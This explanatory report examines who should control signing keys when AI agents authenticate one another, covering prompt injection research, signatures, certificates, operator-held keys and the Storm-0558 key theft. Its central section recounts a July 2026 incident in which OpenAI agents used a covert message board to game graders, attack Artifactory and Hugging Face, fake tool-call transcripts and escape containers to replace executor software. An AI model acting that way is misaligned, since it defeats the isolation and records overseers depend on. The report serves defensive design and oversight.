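# Who should hold the keys when AI agents authenticate one another

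## What a key lets its holder do

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for instance to search files, run code or send messages, and it often works alongside other agents. Authentication between agents means establishing which agent or person sent a message. Agents act on the messages they receive, so anyone who can impersonate a colleague can redirect the work. Cryptographic signatures can establish the sender, but each signature is made with a secret key, and someone has to control that key. The holder could be the operator (the company or person that runs an agent and its infrastructure), the agent itself, or an outside body. A scheme that shuts out impostors may also shut out overseers, meaning whoever has the job of checking and stopping agents.

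Suppose a company has a coordinating agent that assigns work to several others. The agent that manages the company's data receives a message saying that the migration is finished and that it should delete the old customer database. The order may be real, since coordinators do send such orders. It may also come from an outsider who has broken into the channel between the agents, or from text hidden in a document the worker just opened. If the worker obeys a false order, the company loses the data, but refusing a real one stalls the work, and an agent that refuses every order is useless.

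An injected message is text that someone without authority places in an agent's input, intending it to pass for an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025), a review of 85 papers, describes message injection and impersonation as a new channel of attack in systems with several agents. OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes lists of security risks, includes insecure communication between agents in its top ten for agentic applications. Microsoft describes this risk as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages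 where authentication or integrity checks are weak.

### Why the text is not enough

A language model reads its standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and messages from other agents as one stream of text. The surrounding software adds tags to mark each part, and developers train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but the tags do not enforce that difference. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the model processes malicious instructions in a tool's output through the same mechanism as legitimate ones, and is likely to follow instructions whatever their source.

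Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models use tags to identify the source of text. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then wrapped user-style text from 200 real conversations in the tag for tool output and ran the classifiers on four models. The classifiers still gave a 76 to 88 per cent probability that it was user text. In another experiment, an agent had to summarise web pages in which the researchers had hidden a command to send a secret file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied its framing across 212 templates, some of which just stated that the following text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2 per cent of the time when the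 model's activations represented the command least strongly as user text, and 70 per cent of the time when they did so most strongly.

These models date from 2025, and the four that the team probed were of moderate size, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. In a related test, a fake user command alone succeeded only 0 to 2 per cent of the time on all but one of the models. When Ye and colleagues added a passage imitating the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent.

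A filter may not catch the false order before it reaches the worker, because some outside text legitimately contains instructions. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a website that asks a visitor to enter a code sent by email. An agent that ignored every such instruction could not finish its task. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested classifiers on pairs of emails that differed only in one clause, which was appropriate in context in one email and inappropriate in the other. One classifier, Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

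Better models and filters may improve all of these figures, but they cannot remove the difficulty in the database case, because the false order and the true one may be identical. Evidence of who sent the order has to come from something other than its wording.

### Hashes, signatures and shared secrets

A hash function turns a message of any length into a value of fixed length, its hash. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says a good hash function must make it infeasible to find a message that produces a given hash, or two messages that produce the same one. If someone removes the word "old" from "delete the old customer database", the hash changes. But a hash alone is no evidence of who sent the message, because computing it takes no secret. An attacker who alters the message can attach a new hash.

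A signer uses a secret private key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who could use the private key approved the message and that nobody has altered it since.

RSA, one of the signature algorithms that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves, works on remainders. In an example with small numbers, multiplying the primes 5 and 11 gives the modulus, 55. The public key is the modulus and a public exponent, here 3, and the private key is the modulus and a private exponent, here 27. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and use it to find the private exponent. Multiplying the two exponents must give a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40, and 3 × 27 = 81 does. Because of that relation, raising a number to one exponent undoes raising it to the other,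 when only remainders on division by 55 are kept.

Suppose that the deletion order has the hash 8. The coordinator raises 8 to the private exponent and keeps the remainder after division by 55 (the operation that mathematicians write as "mod 55"):

8²⁷ mod 55 = 2

The signature is 2, and the coordinator sends it along with the order. The worker computes the hash of the order as it arrived, gets 8, and raises the signature to the public exponent:

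2³ mod 55 = 8

The two values agree, so the worker accepts the signature. If someone had changed the order on the way and its hash had become 9, the check would have failed, since 2 cubed is still 8.

To sign the altered order, a forger needs a number whose cube leaves the remainder 9. With a modulus of 55, trial and error finds it on the fourth attempt, since 4³ is 64, or 55 + 9. Anyone can also factor 55 into 5 and 11 and use them to derive the private exponent. Real keys are much larger, to make both shortcuts impractical. NIST requires a modulus of at least 2,048 bits (more than 600 decimal digits) and a public exponent above 65,536. In its 2025 draft, NIST still expects future quantum computers to break RSA, and a move to other algorithms is under way. The new algorithms use different arithmetic, but they still use a private key to sign and a public key to check the signature.

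Ordinary software has to check each signature before the message reaches the worker's model, and drop any message that fails. If the model instead relied on the words "signature verified" in its input, a forger could type those words too. David C similarly advises developers to rely more on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what a system can do than on keeping bad text away from the model. Even then, a valid signature only ties the order to a key. If the coordinator is following an injected message, it will sign the deletion order and the check will pass.

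A message authentication code is a check value that sender and recipient both compute with one shared secret. It takes less computation than a signature, but anyone who can check a code can also make one. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) studies a system of six agents that analyse financial documents, including an orchestrator and an agent that writes code. If all six shared a secret, the code agent could produce an order that the others would accept as the orchestrator's. Giving each pair of agents its own secret solves this but requires 15 secrets, whereas signatures would need six key pairs. Even when only two agents know a secret, the code can't prove to an outsider which of them wrote the message. A signature can, as long as nobody else can use the signer's private key. This property is called non-repudiation, because the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

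Signing an order doesn't hide its text, so anyone who handles it along the way can read it. Encryption makes the text unintelligible to everyone who lacks the right decryption key. The sender can encrypt with a secret key shared with the recipient, or with the recipient's public key, in which case only the recipient's private key can decrypt the message. A system can sign, encrypt, or do both. NIST forbids using a signing key pair for any other purpose, so an agent that does both under NIST's rules needs separate keys for signing and encryption.

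### Tying a key to a name

The check is only as reliable as the worker's reason for thinking that the public key belongs to the coordinator. The calculation will come out right for any working key pair, and NIST points out that anyone who has one can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States.

The usual remedy is a certificate, which states that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. A certificate authority signs it after checking the requester's identity. The worker checks the certificate with the authority's public key, then takes the coordinator's public key from the certificate and uses that key to check the order. The worker must already have the authority's public key, typically because whoever set up the worker installed it. A key that serves as the starting point for trusting other keys is called a root of trust.

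Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, uses signatures on the card that an agent uses to describe itself. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signer first puts the card's fields into a standard order with standard spacing, so that both sides hash exactly the same characters. The verifier fetches the key identified in the signature from a published key set and checks the signature against the card. If a character has changed, the hash will be different. The verifier still needs an independent reason to trust the key set, because an impostor can publish one too.

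Agents can also authenticate one another without an authority. Under trust on first use, a recipient accepts the first public key it sees under a name, without anyone vouching for it, and expects the same key afterward. This protects against impostors only if the recipient has already accepted the real agent's key. Some of OpenAI's agents signed messages on this basis in July 2026, on a message board that, according to Redwood Research, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had come to share.

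Suppose the coordinator once signed a legitimate order to delete a test database, and the worker later built a new one under the same name. An attacker who kept a copy of the order can send it again, and the signature will still be valid. To prevent such replays, the signed text has to include something that makes it usable only once, such as a serial number, an expiry time or a random value that the recipient has just issued. It should also name the recipient, or another worker will accept it too.

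Keys also leak, and agents can go wrong while their keys still work. Revocation means declaring a key or credential no longer valid, which a certificate authority does by publishing a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn. The list has no effect on recipients that don't check it. It also doesn't settle whether to trust older messages. In an example from NIST, a recipient who has stored a signed message safely since day 1 may still rely on it after learning that the key leaked on day 15, but should not have the same confidence in a message that surfaces later. If the root authority's key leaks, every participant has to install a new root of trust. Under trust on first use, no authority can revoke a key, so each recipient has to decide for itself whether to stop accepting it.

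### Five powers

"Holding the keys" to a group of agents can mean having any of five powers. A system can give these powers to different parties, and some of them require no key. The table shows what gives each power and how an overseer who suspects the deletion order could use it.

| Power | Key or position that gives it | Use against the deletion order |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | A place on the route, if messages travel unencrypted; otherwise a decryption key, or access to a machine that runs one of the agents | Find out about the order and raise the alarm |
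| Blocking messages | Control of the route, or of the software that feeds the worker; no key | Keep the order from arriving |
| Revoking an identity | The certificate authority's signing key, or control of the list of valid keys that recipients consult | Withdraw the coordinator's key, so that the worker rejects the order |
| Giving orders in one's own name | A signing key of one's own, and a rule in the worker that gives that key authority | Send "do not delete", signed as the overseer |
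| Sending messages in an agent's name | The agent's private signing key or shared secret, control of the machine that signs for it, or the certificate authority's signing key | Send "order withdrawn", signed as the coordinator |

A relay that passes on encrypted messages cannot read them, but it can still block them. It has to choose which ones to block by sender, address or time, because it cannot inspect the contents to find the dangerous ones. Whoever runs the machines at either end can still read the text, because an ordinary model needs unencrypted input. An operator can therefore log everything its own agents receive and send without breaking the encryption.

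Whether an agent follows an order that an overseer signs in its own name depends more on permission than on cryptography. NIST distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines what they may do. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes a six-agent system in which each agent has a boundary that defines which other agents may send it messages. An overseer outside a worker's boundary could send a validly signed "do not delete", but the worker would have no reason to act on it. If a rule lets the worker accept the overseer's orders, the overseer doesn't need access to any agent's private key, and the record correctly shows who stopped the deletion.

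Whoever controls an agent's private key can send messages in the agent's name. Forging here means sending a message that others will accept as coming from an agent that did not send it, whether the sender is a thief or an overseer with good reasons. Forging does not require a copy of the key. Hardware can lock a key away so that nobody ever sees it, but anyone who can instruct that hardware to sign can still get valid signatures. Custody therefore means control over the use of a private key. An agent's custody of its key may be less exclusive than it looks. NIST warns that a party that generates a key pair for someone else knows the private key, so the owner has to trust that party not to impersonate them. NIST's key-management draft allows a process to own a key but makes a human sponsor responsible for managing it, including generating and replacing it.

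The damage from a leaked key depends on the type of key. A leaked decryption key can expose both past and future messages. A signing key doesn't expose messages, but anyone who holds it can forge the agent's signature, which casts doubt on everything the agent has signed, including genuine messages. In key escrow, a party outside the conversation keeps the keys or can recover them. Because decryption and signing keys are separate, escrow can be limited to decryption keys.

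Other powers are harder to separate. NIST notes that anyone who obtains a certificate authority's signing key can issue both false certificates and false revocation lists. An authority that can revoke the coordinator's key can therefore also certify its own key under the coordinator's name and use it to send orders, unless the designers use a separate key for revocation. With message authentication codes, an auditor who is given the key to check messages can also forge them. An operator with full control of the machines, the network and the certificates has all five powers, whatever its policy on using them.

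An operator, an agent, an outside registry and an overseer could each have some of these powers without the rest, so the question is which powers each should have.

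## How OpenAI's agents began signing messages in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It gave tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them began sharing an unsanctioned message board, where anyone could post under any name. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they used the board to look for ways to fool the scoring system. On the morning of 13 July some of them began signing their messages with keys they had made themselves.

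Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own technical report, released the same day, describes a "more structured protocol" that agents developed for directing messages and resolving conflicts, but doesn't mention signatures.

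### A board without authentication

Each message on the board was the name of a directory. The agents could create directories in the cache of Artifactory, a software repository they all used, and any agent that listed the cache could read the names. They started each name with "zz" so that their listing tool, which sorted in reverse alphabetical order, would show the messages first. From 8 to 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files this way. The board replaced an earlier one that OpenAI had cut off, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026).

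The sender's name was part of the text. Agents chose their own names, often from their task number, so agents with the same task could have very similar names, such as 23619B and 23619E. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task also took a name beginning with PHASEONE. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project. Once they could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, they concluded that a name usually belonged to one agent, with occasional cases of mistaken identity. Writing style was probably little help in telling agents apart, since about 95 per cent of those involved in the incident ran on the same internal research model.

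An agent couldn't even be sure that it had written the messages under its own name. Agents ran in containers that sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages under its name that it did not remember sending. An agent in that position would not be able to tell whether it had lost the memory of sending them or been impersonated.

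### HOLD, GO and VETO

Agents nonetheless gave one another orders over this board, and often obeyed them. HOLD was an order to pause or to leave something alone, GO authorised an action, and VETO blocked one. Agents also named an "owner" for some shared resources, the only agent that should change them. Wijk and colleagues counted 3,810 coordination messages between 7 and 13 July, including these orders as well as plans, claims to tasks and confirmations.

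In one case, an agent called B owned a file that its team had placed in the cache. The file disappeared and B stopped responding. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to upload it because the rules allowed only the owner to write. D looked up what the team had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when no one vetoed it. B later returned, thanked D for taking over, and declared a hold on further changes. In Wijk and colleagues' account, only the name connected the returning agent with the original B.

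Some orders had higher stakes. One agent, which had gained access to email credentials, asked the others for "CONSENT or VETO" before writing to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. A different agent considered taking down the program it needed for its own task, as an experiment for the group. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. It received a GO on condition that it accepted "permadeath", and decided to proceed.

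The system did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD, and blamed a reckless or malicious agent. These orders worked only if other agents chose to follow them, so a GO sent under a false name could trigger the same actions as a real one.

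### The morning of 13 July

By 13 July the board was much quieter because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about 01:30 the day before. Some of the remaining agents were trying to break into Artifactory. The timeline in OpenAI's report shows that they had an attack ready by 03:06 UTC but were waiting for a coordination signal before using it. It therefore mattered a good deal who sent that signal.

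At around 07:00 an agent posted that it had "accidentally impersonated" another because of "handle confusion". It had posted under the other agent's name, and the post had triggered an action on something the agents called node4. Wijk and colleagues describe the response as undesired but do not say what the action was.

OpenAI also gave the investigators a fragment of reasoning in which a different agent considered whether another agent was deliberately using a false name, perhaps maliciously: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone." Wijk and colleagues present this fragment alongside the accident but do not say which message the agent was reasoning about or when.

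The first public key appeared at 07:33. It belonged to CDA23, an agent that was coordinating the work against Artifactory and, with less certainty, what remained of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CDA23 also posted a signed message:

`CDA_POLICY1_futureGO_needs_AUTH1_sig_due_spoof0723`

The message meant that, because of a spoof, future GO orders would need a signature matching the key called AUTH1. The number is probably a time, since other messages on the board write the hour and minute the same way. If so, the spoof CDA23 was referring to happened at 07:23, ten minutes before the key appeared.

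The policy's wording does not make clear whether it applied to every GO order or only to those in CDA23's own name, and Wijk and colleagues do not settle the question. If it applied only to orders in CDA23's name, it protected that name from impostors. If it applied to every GO order, no action could go ahead without CDA23's key, giving CDA23 power over every other agent that followed the policy.

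Two more signed messages soon followed. One was a plan that asked some agents to hold, and the other was a question. Several agents had already checked the signature on the first message. One of them also checked these two, and at about 08:00 it posted a reply that began `AUTH1_verified__YES_authorize` and ended `I_HOLD`. With this reply, the agent confirmed the signatures, approved a step in the plan, and agreed to wait. The reply has no signature in the version Wijk and colleagues reproduce, so another agent could have posted the same approval under any name.

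At 08:46, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents carried out the attack on Artifactory. Neither report establishes whether a signed GO released it.

### How a signed message worked

CDA23 posted its public key under the name `zzCDA23AUTH1`. Signed messages had the form `message_text__S<signature>`, with slight variations between agents. To check one, a reader had to separate the text from the signature, find the sender's posted key, and run a verification program on all three.

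The algorithm was Ed25519, which does the same job as RSA with different arithmetic and much shorter keys and signatures. A public key is 32 bytes long and a signature is 64. To put these into a directory name, the agents used an encoding that stores 6 bits per character, so a public key took 43 characters and a signature took 86. A signature made with the shortest RSA key that NIST allows would have taken 342 characters. Messages on the board had a length limit, so short signatures were convenient, but there is no evidence that CDA23 chose Ed25519 for that reason.

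The scheme relied on trust on first use. Wijk and colleagues note that no root of trust backed the identity an agent first claimed. One agent could have posted several keys under different names and appeared to be a group.

This weakness was greatest at the start. CDA23 introduced its key because nobody could trust the names on the board, but it had to announce the key on that same board. An impostor could have posted a key as CDA23 first, and other agents might then have rejected the real CDA23 as a forger. Nothing suggests that this happened. An agent that had been working with CDA23 could also judge whether the new messages fitted CDA23's earlier plans.

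The format also had no built-in way to stop someone from replaying an old GO order, so signers had to put any serial number or expiry time in the text themselves. Wijk and colleagues don't describe a procedure for replacing or revoking a key. If a private key had leaked, its owner could have posted a warning, but anyone else who held the key could have posted one too.

### How many agents signed, and how many checked

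Signing spread quickly. Six names had keys by 08:01, 14 by 09:00, and 19 by 09:51. Wijk and colleagues found no more that day. One of the agents that followed CDA23 planned to use its key only for important GO orders and acknowledgements, because it thought this could make coordination more trustworthy. It first had to work around incompatible versions of the cryptography software.

The 19 names accounted for 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. CDA23 accounted for 90, OURBOT195 for 51 and LD62943C for 44, which together made up 43 per cent of the total. Three other names were used only once.

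The board held 63,363 messages with recognisable content, excluding files, so about 0.7 per cent of them were signed. That figure understates how much agents used signing once it existed, because the total includes messages from 8 July, when the board started, and signing began only on the last morning. Some agents also meant to sign only their most important orders. A fairer measure would be the share of GO orders after 07:33 on 13 July that were signed, but Wijk and colleagues do not give it.

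Wijk and colleagues counted valid signatures by collecting the keys that agents had posted and searching for messages that ended in a string of the right length. An AI agent then tested each candidate against the 19 keys. The count is among the investigation's more reliable numbers because a signature either matches a key or does not, whereas much of the other work depended on AI agents' judgement of long and confusing transcripts. It is still a minimum, because the search could miss signatures in an unusual format. Wijk and colleagues also don't report how many candidates failed the test. A failed signature could have been a mistake or an attempted forgery, and the count of valid signatures doesn't show whether either occurred.

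It is much less clear whether recipients checked the signatures. In one transcript, an agent asked itself whether it should verify a signature, observed that the message looked as though FreshX had signed it, and ran the script. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. A forger could have fooled it by putting FreshX's name and 86 random characters in the message.

Each agent on this board had to decide for itself whether to run the check. Wijk and colleagues do not describe any software that filtered out unsigned orders, though the agents could have written it and did build other automatic tools, including one that recorded container resets.

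Wijk and colleagues call the scheme "effective" in one place and say in another that agents may not have followed it reliably. Both can be true, since the signatures worked as cryptography and at least some agents verified them before acting. But the researchers report no case where a failed check exposed a false order, so there is no direct evidence that the scheme ever stopped an impostor. They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for analysis, tended to adopt the perspective of the agents in the transcripts and may have made their coordination look more impressive than it was.

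Signing outlasted the agents that started it. A later group rediscovered the board, picked up the practice from the old messages, and posted many more signed messages of its own. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this activity because it happened after 13 July, the last day OpenAI had opened to the investigation. They give no figures for the later group, and it may have checked signatures more carefully than the earlier agents, or less.

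### Whom the signatures were meant to keep out

All the recorded reasons for signing concern other agents. An agent had caused the known impersonation, CDA23's policy cited a spoof, and the agent that worried about malice had "another agent" in mind. Wijk and colleagues say the purpose was to prevent impersonation or spoofing "by other agents". They believe CDA23 wanted agents to be able to prove their identity when they gave HOLD, GO and VETO orders, which fits CDA23's role as a coordinator.

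The documented trigger for signing was an accident. Signatures are useful even among agents that trust each other completely, because an agent that confuses two names still can't sign with the other agent's key. Some agents did suspect malice, so adversaries may have been part of the motive, but the use of signatures alone doesn't show that the agents were defending against adversaries, human or otherwise.

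The evidence that the agents had humans in mind is even weaker. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for attempts to deceive humans and found only rare, weak examples. In the clearest, agents gave malicious changes at Hugging Face bland descriptions that would look innocent to a human reader. Another agent considered keeping a method off the board to avoid a "service patch", which may have meant a human response. None of the examples involves signing. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, one blamed the errors it was getting on maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait.

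The scheme's design points the same way. Anyone at OpenAI who opened the cache could have read the signed plans. Agents on the board did know how to encrypt. Wijk and colleagues identified 28 files in the format that OpenSSL, a common cryptography program, produces when it encrypts data with a password. They do not say what the files contained or from whom they were meant to be hidden. Still, an agent that wanted to keep its orders from human readers could have encrypted them, and the signed messages Wijk and colleagues quote are in plain text.

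These findings can't rule out that CDA23 was also thinking of humans, because Wijk and colleagues never read its reasoning. Its transcript was not in the first set OpenAI gave them, and they ran out of time to look for it in the larger set they received later. That set covers agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, so it probably includes the transcript. For now, the account of CDA23's motive rests on its messages and role. The search for deception of humans also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

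Whatever CDA23 intended, the signature check would have treated an OpenAI employee and a rogue agent alike, because neither could sign as CDA23 without its private key. An overseer who posted a false HOLD in CDA23's name would have had to obtain the key or hope that nobody checked. If CDA23 kept the key in a container that OpenAI ran, staff could in principle have copied it. OpenAI did not need the key to close the board, and on 20 July it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

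## The case for keys held by the operator

OpenAI's agents made their own key pairs in July 2026. Cloud providers and enterprise security specialists recommend that the operator issue the keys instead and keep the private keys in infrastructure the model cannot reach. They see an agent as another program in a data centre, and companies have long issued and revoked identities for programs.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out this view in detail. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and was written by six people from companies that include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. It defines an agent as a workload (a running piece of software) that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools until it reaches a stopping condition. The model is therefore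 a service that the agent calls, rather than the agent itself. Identity and keys belong to the software, and the draft forbids giving the model access to any credentials, so that an injected message can't trick it into revealing them. "Agent" usually means the model and its software together, but the operator can give the two different access.

IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article by people behind the draft, calls the problem an "assembly gap". It argues that companies already authenticate programs on a huge scale, yet each new proposal for agent identity was reinventing the parts. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and was continuing it under a new name.

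Accountability is the other main argument. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to tell later whether the person or the agent acted. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that runs it. Many companies agree. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of comments sent to NIST, lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those that favour unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Some of them have a commercial interest. GoDaddy, for instance, sells internet domain names and proposed a naming service for agents based on them.

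### One order, from credential to expiry

The coordinator that orders another agent to delete the old customer database has no key when its software starts. It can get one through SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, a widely used open standard for giving workloads an identity. According to the CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, SPIRE examines attributes of the software and its environment and, if they pass, issues short-lived keys. The coordinator gets a name, such as `spiffe://company.example/coordinator`, and a certificate, which lasts one hour by default, according to Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*, a vendor's guide.

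SPIFFE's interface also gives the private key to the coordinator's software, which can sign with it. The model doesn't see the key, but many agents can run commands, and a command with the same privileges as the software might be able to get the key from the same interface. An operator that wants to keep the key from the model therefore has to run the model's commands in a more restricted environment. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends a design with more separation, in which a key management service holds the private key and signs the orders that the coordinator's software sends it.

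In both designs, the model can still obtain signatures, because the software will sign orders that the model writes, including any that an injected message prompts. But the model can't access the key, so it can't copy it to another machine or keep signing after the operator cuts off access to the service. It also can't sign as another agent, provided that each agent's software may use only that agent's key.

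A signature stays attached to an instruction all the way to the recipient. AWS points out that an encrypted connection stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue, where someone could alter it before the recipient collects it. Kasselman and colleagues add that proxies and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and start another, so the recipient may learn only the identity of the last machine on the route. AWS still considers a secure connection sufficient for most direct messages within a trust zone, a group of agents that the operator trusts equally. It recommends signatures for messages that cross zones or pass through intermediaries, and when the recipient needs proof of which agent sent an instruction.

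AWS also advises using separate keys for each trust zone, so that a leak in one zone doesn't expose the others. But if all the agents in a zone share one signing key, a signature identifies only the zone, and any of them could sign as the coordinator. AWS promises proof of the individual sender, and for that the operator needs a key for each agent as well as a boundary around each zone.

Before passing the order to the model, the worker's software checks the signature and whether the coordinator may order a deletion. For an action this serious, the operator can require a person's approval. The draft on the IETF's site (2026) describes a server that sends a request to the person's phone, separately from the agent. A click on "allow" in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation. Fisher and Galluzzo warn against relying on such requests too often, because people who receive many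 start to approve them without thinking.

The operator then logs the decision. The draft requires each entry to identify the agent, the person or system it was acting for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. Entries must also include any revocation and its cause.

Finally, the certificate expires. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation, since an operator that has lost confidence in the coordinator can decline to renew its certificate. But an hour is a long time for agents, and one of those in the July incident allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. The draft therefore also provides for warning signals, and a recipient that learns of a revocation must stop relying on earlier approvals. However, recipients don't have to subscribe to the signals. A central signing service has an advantage here because it can refuse the coordinator's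 next request immediately, without help from recipients, though it can't take back a signed order that is already in a queue.

### Who signs the record

A stronger argument for operator-held keys is based on the record of what an agent did. When a model issues a command, a program called the executor runs it and returns the output. The transcript of these exchanges is usually the main evidence of the agent's conduct, and it is much less reliable if the agent can change it.

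In July, agents faked tool calls in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. The agents started by adding false output to the results of real commands. Eventually some escaped their container and replaced part of the software that executed commands, so that the transcript could show one command while another ran.

Under the stronger design, the executor signs each record with a key that the agent can't use. The record contains the command as the executor received it, the output, the time and the agent's identity. An agent could still write a false account of its work, but it couldn't sign that account as the executor.

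Because signatures on separate records don't reveal a missing one, the executor can link the records in a hash chain, where each record includes the hash of the one before. If someone deletes record 57, the hash in record 58 won't match the record now before it. Someone with the executor's key could still rebuild the chain from that point and sign it again. To make this detectable, the executor can regularly send its latest hash to someone outside the operator's control, who can later compare it with the chain. It can also replace its signing key at intervals and destroy the old one, so that someone who steals the current key can't re-sign records from before that key was in use.

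The IETF draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident but leaves the method open. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to log agents' "actions and intent" verifiably. An executor can attest to actions, but the evidence of intent is mostly text that the model wrote, and a signature on that text shows only that the model produced it.

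The July incident also shows why the signer has to run on a machine that the agent's commands can't change. If the executor had kept its key in the software that the agents replaced, the agents could have used it to sign false records. Investigators can also compare the executor's records with a log from the system the agent acted on, such as the database server's own list of deletions.

### A stolen signing key: Storm-0558

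Central keys are simpler for the operator, but anyone who steals one can forge messages from every identity that depends on it. In 2023, Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, stole such a key from Microsoft. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel.

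When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 had a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. With it, the group could write a token in anyone's name with a genuine signature.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed, so it was still valid when it was used to open government mailboxes. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No system alerted anyone to the age of the keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys at one shared address without adequately updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. As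 a result, the business email service accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could have taken far more, because the key worked for essentially any account on the service.

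The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day they saw alerts from a rule they had built on a detailed access log. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The company at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took until 26 June to realise that they were forging tokens. It investigated 46 hypotheses about how they got the key, but when the Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the theft had happened.

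Revocation worked once Microsoft knew which key to revoke. It invalidated the key on 24 June and soon cleared stored data that might have kept old tokens working. Storm-0558 went back to phishing almost immediately. Revocation also helped investigators, because Microsoft no longer used the key and any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders.

The stolen key signed login tokens for people, not messages between agents, but workload identity has a similar weak point. By default, a SPIRE server uses one certificate to sign the identities of all the workloads in its domain, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*. A thief with the matching private key could issue a new certificate in the coordinator's name every hour, so the one-hour lifetime of those certificates would not keep the thief out.

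### How far the remedies go

Microsoft's main response was to make its signing keys harder to copy. By September 2024 it had moved them into hardware security modules (devices that sign without releasing the key) and automated key replacement, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). It then moved the consumer signing service to virtual machines with extra protection against their host, and later reported doing the same with about 95 per cent of the machines that sign for business accounts.

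An intruder who wants signatures from the hardware has to request them through the signing service, where the operator can see the requests. AWS recommends alarms for sudden jumps in signing and for signatures requested by agents that should only be checking them. These alarms do little against a thief who has a copy of the key, because the thief can sign on a private computer. Hardware storage and monitoring are therefore much more useful together.

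The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. If Microsoft had done this, a key from 2016 would not have worked in 2023. Frequent replacement limits the damage from one theft, though an intruder who stays in the system may be able to steal the next key too.

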